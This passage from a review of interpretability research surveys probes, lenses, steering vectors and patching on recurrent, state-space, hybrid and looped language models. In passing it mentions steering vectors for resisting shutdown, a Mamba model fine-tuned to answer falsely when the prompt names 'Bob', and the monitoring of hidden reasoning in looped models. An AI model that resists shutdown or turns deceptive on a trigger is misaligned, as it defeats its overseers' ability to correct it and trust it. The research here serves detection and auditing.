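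Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much the descriptions help with auditing. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the original text. The hidden states evidently contained information that the model did not use when answering from the text.

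Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. All the test scores improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on book periods and on naming the mathematical methods behind an answer later declined, even while reconstruction was still improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

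In another test, the researchers showed the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, and used the descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused its mistake. Changes to the method hardly improved these judgements. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that autoencoders of this kind were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

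Compute also limits the method. It generates about 500 tokens of description for each hidden state, so reading every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders take much less compute, but they may miss information that isn't stored as a direction. A natural language autoencoder could in principle read a magnitude code like the one in the small GRUs, though none of these studies tested that.

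### Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied interpretability tools built for transformers to Mamba and to RWKV, a recurrent design that uses a form of linear attention. They compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion weights with BTLM, a transformer of about 3 billion weights. Both models had the same pre-training data, so the comparison is an unusually fair test of architecture.

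Each steering vector was the average difference between the model's hidden states for answers that showed some behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and for paired answers that did not. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in the transformer. It hardly affected sycophancy in either model. In a larger RWKV model, the effects were often smaller than in Llama 2 but more consistent.

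Researchers can also directly steer a recurrent model's memory, called its state. Adding a vector to RWKV's state just before its answer made it write a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering only one, but the combined effect was less than the sum of the two, perhaps because changes in the residual stream already alter the state.

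Another tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the network, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a small learned correction for each layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

Paulo and colleagues then fine-tuned Mamba to answer falsely when the prompt contained "Bob" and truthfully when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The better probes ranked true answers above false ones more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results for the transformer were similar. So a probe could recover the correct answer from a recurrent model even when its output was false, at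 least for this artificial kind of dishonesty.

These methods transferred well because Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream, as transformers do. Steering vectors and lenses use this stream and don't require attention heads. We therefore can't infer much from this success about how well the same tools would work on a one-layer GRU.

Some later work required more adaptation. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to find the parts of Mamba that limited its performance. Mamba has no attention heads, so they used its update formula to calculate how much each earlier token influenced each later one. They then looked for a layer that seemed to force information through a narrow set of channels, and multiplied selected parts of its hidden state by 2 or 5. This improved performance by an average of 8.27 per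 cent across seven models and six tests, without adjustment for each task.

The improvement is useful, but it isn't strong evidence for a narrow bottleneck, because in the smallest Mamba model the method selected 668 of the 768 parts of the state, or 87 per cent. Mohan and colleagues also retrained Mamba with a modified architecture, which did better on long texts, but they made seven changes at once, so we can't tell whether removing the bottleneck helped.

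### Recurrent layers and attention in one circuit

Researchers can use hybrids to test how recurrent layers and attention work together. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested the hypothesis that attention layers do all the retrieval and recurrent layers contribute nothing. Experiments in *Who Asks, Who Answers* contradict that hypothesis for Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. The models read a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and had to give the value for one word. Removing only the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less.

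In the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, the three recurrent layers just before a particular attention layer prepared that layer's query. Removing their contribution almost stopped the attention layer from attending to the right pair, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. An auditor who only removed the contribution and checked the answers would have concluded that the three recurrent layers were unimportant.

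Copying activations between runs led to a different conclusion. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the output of the three layers at the final token from the first run into the second, and the model then answered the first question in 99 per cent of cases. Copying only the recurrent state worked equally well, which shows that the state already contained the word to look up.

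The same function also transferred between designs. The researchers removed the corresponding layers from Granite, which uses Mamba-2, and inserted those from Qwen, which uses Gated DeltaNet, with a simple translation between the two models' hidden states. Accuracy recovered from almost zero to between 92 and 94 per cent. Transfer in the other direction worked well for the small models but poorly for the large ones, where the function was split differently between layers. In Qwen models with 27 billion weights or more, no single group of layers could redirect the answer, so an explanation that holds across recurrent designs can still fail in larger models.

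### Reading a loop

A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so researchers must also choose which pass to read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results of arithmetic problems in Huginn, a looped model by Geiping and colleagues, and found only limited evidence of a readable chain of reasoning. What the hidden states seemed to contain depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

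*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) traced part of this problem to the tool. A Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in one hidden state would affect a later one, and uses the result to translate the earlier state into tokens. When researchers fitted the lens to Ouro's final output, it produced only punctuation from the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, a single lens worked across only about two loops, so the researchers needed a series of lenses there too.

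Loops can make a model's internals easier to read once researchers know where to look. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each loop often goes through the same sequence of stages as a complete ordinary transformer. In three of the four models they examined, each layer's hidden state settled to almost the same value on every loop, and its attention pattern also settled. In the fourth, Ouro, the hidden states kept drifting, and its pattern changed when it ran for more loops than in training.

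*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models and also found that attention heads kept their roles from one loop to the next. In six of the models, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens had reached their final prediction after the first loop. Huginn's predictions settled more gradually, with 33 per cent final after one loop. Most of the models did not change their predictions more often on harder mathematics problems.

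This suggests that these models use much less hidden serial reasoning than their depth allows. But an average over all tokens includes many easy ones, such as the second half of a common phrase, and a few hard tokens may determine whether the answer is right. The models also have at most 3.5 billion weights.

Causal tests can also mislead. Huginn and two other models receive the prompt again on every loop and learn to recover from a random starting state. Noise 50 times as large as that state barely affected their answers, while noise only four times as large ruined the answers of models that receive the prompt once. Editing Huginn's starting state may therefore have no effect because later loops erase the edit, even if the same information matters later.

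### How much of the difficulty comes from architecture

Several of these failures disappeared when researchers changed the tool without changing the model. Ouro became readable with a separate lens for each loop, and most methods that use the residual stream worked on Mamba. Recurrence doesn't require the magnitude code either, since larger GRUs solved the same task with directions. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from using tools in settings they weren't designed or fitted for.

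Architecture matters more when researchers want to know which earlier words affected an output. In a transformer, they can identify the positions an attention head took information from, though each position may also contain information about its neighbours. In a recurrent layer, they have to work out each token's contribution from the update formula. But the layer's state contains everything it carries forward, so they can copy or change all of it at once.

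Hidden-state feedback could be much harder to trace because it lengthens the path an explanation has to follow. If an approximate copy of a model preserves 99.9 per cent of the relevant signal at each layer, 97 per cent is left after 32 layers. After 1,000 steps of feedback through those layers, or 32,000 layers in all, practically nothing is left. Researchers could save the hidden state at every feedback step and explain each step separately, much as they did with Ouro's loops, but they would then have to show that the explanations fit together over the whole calculation.
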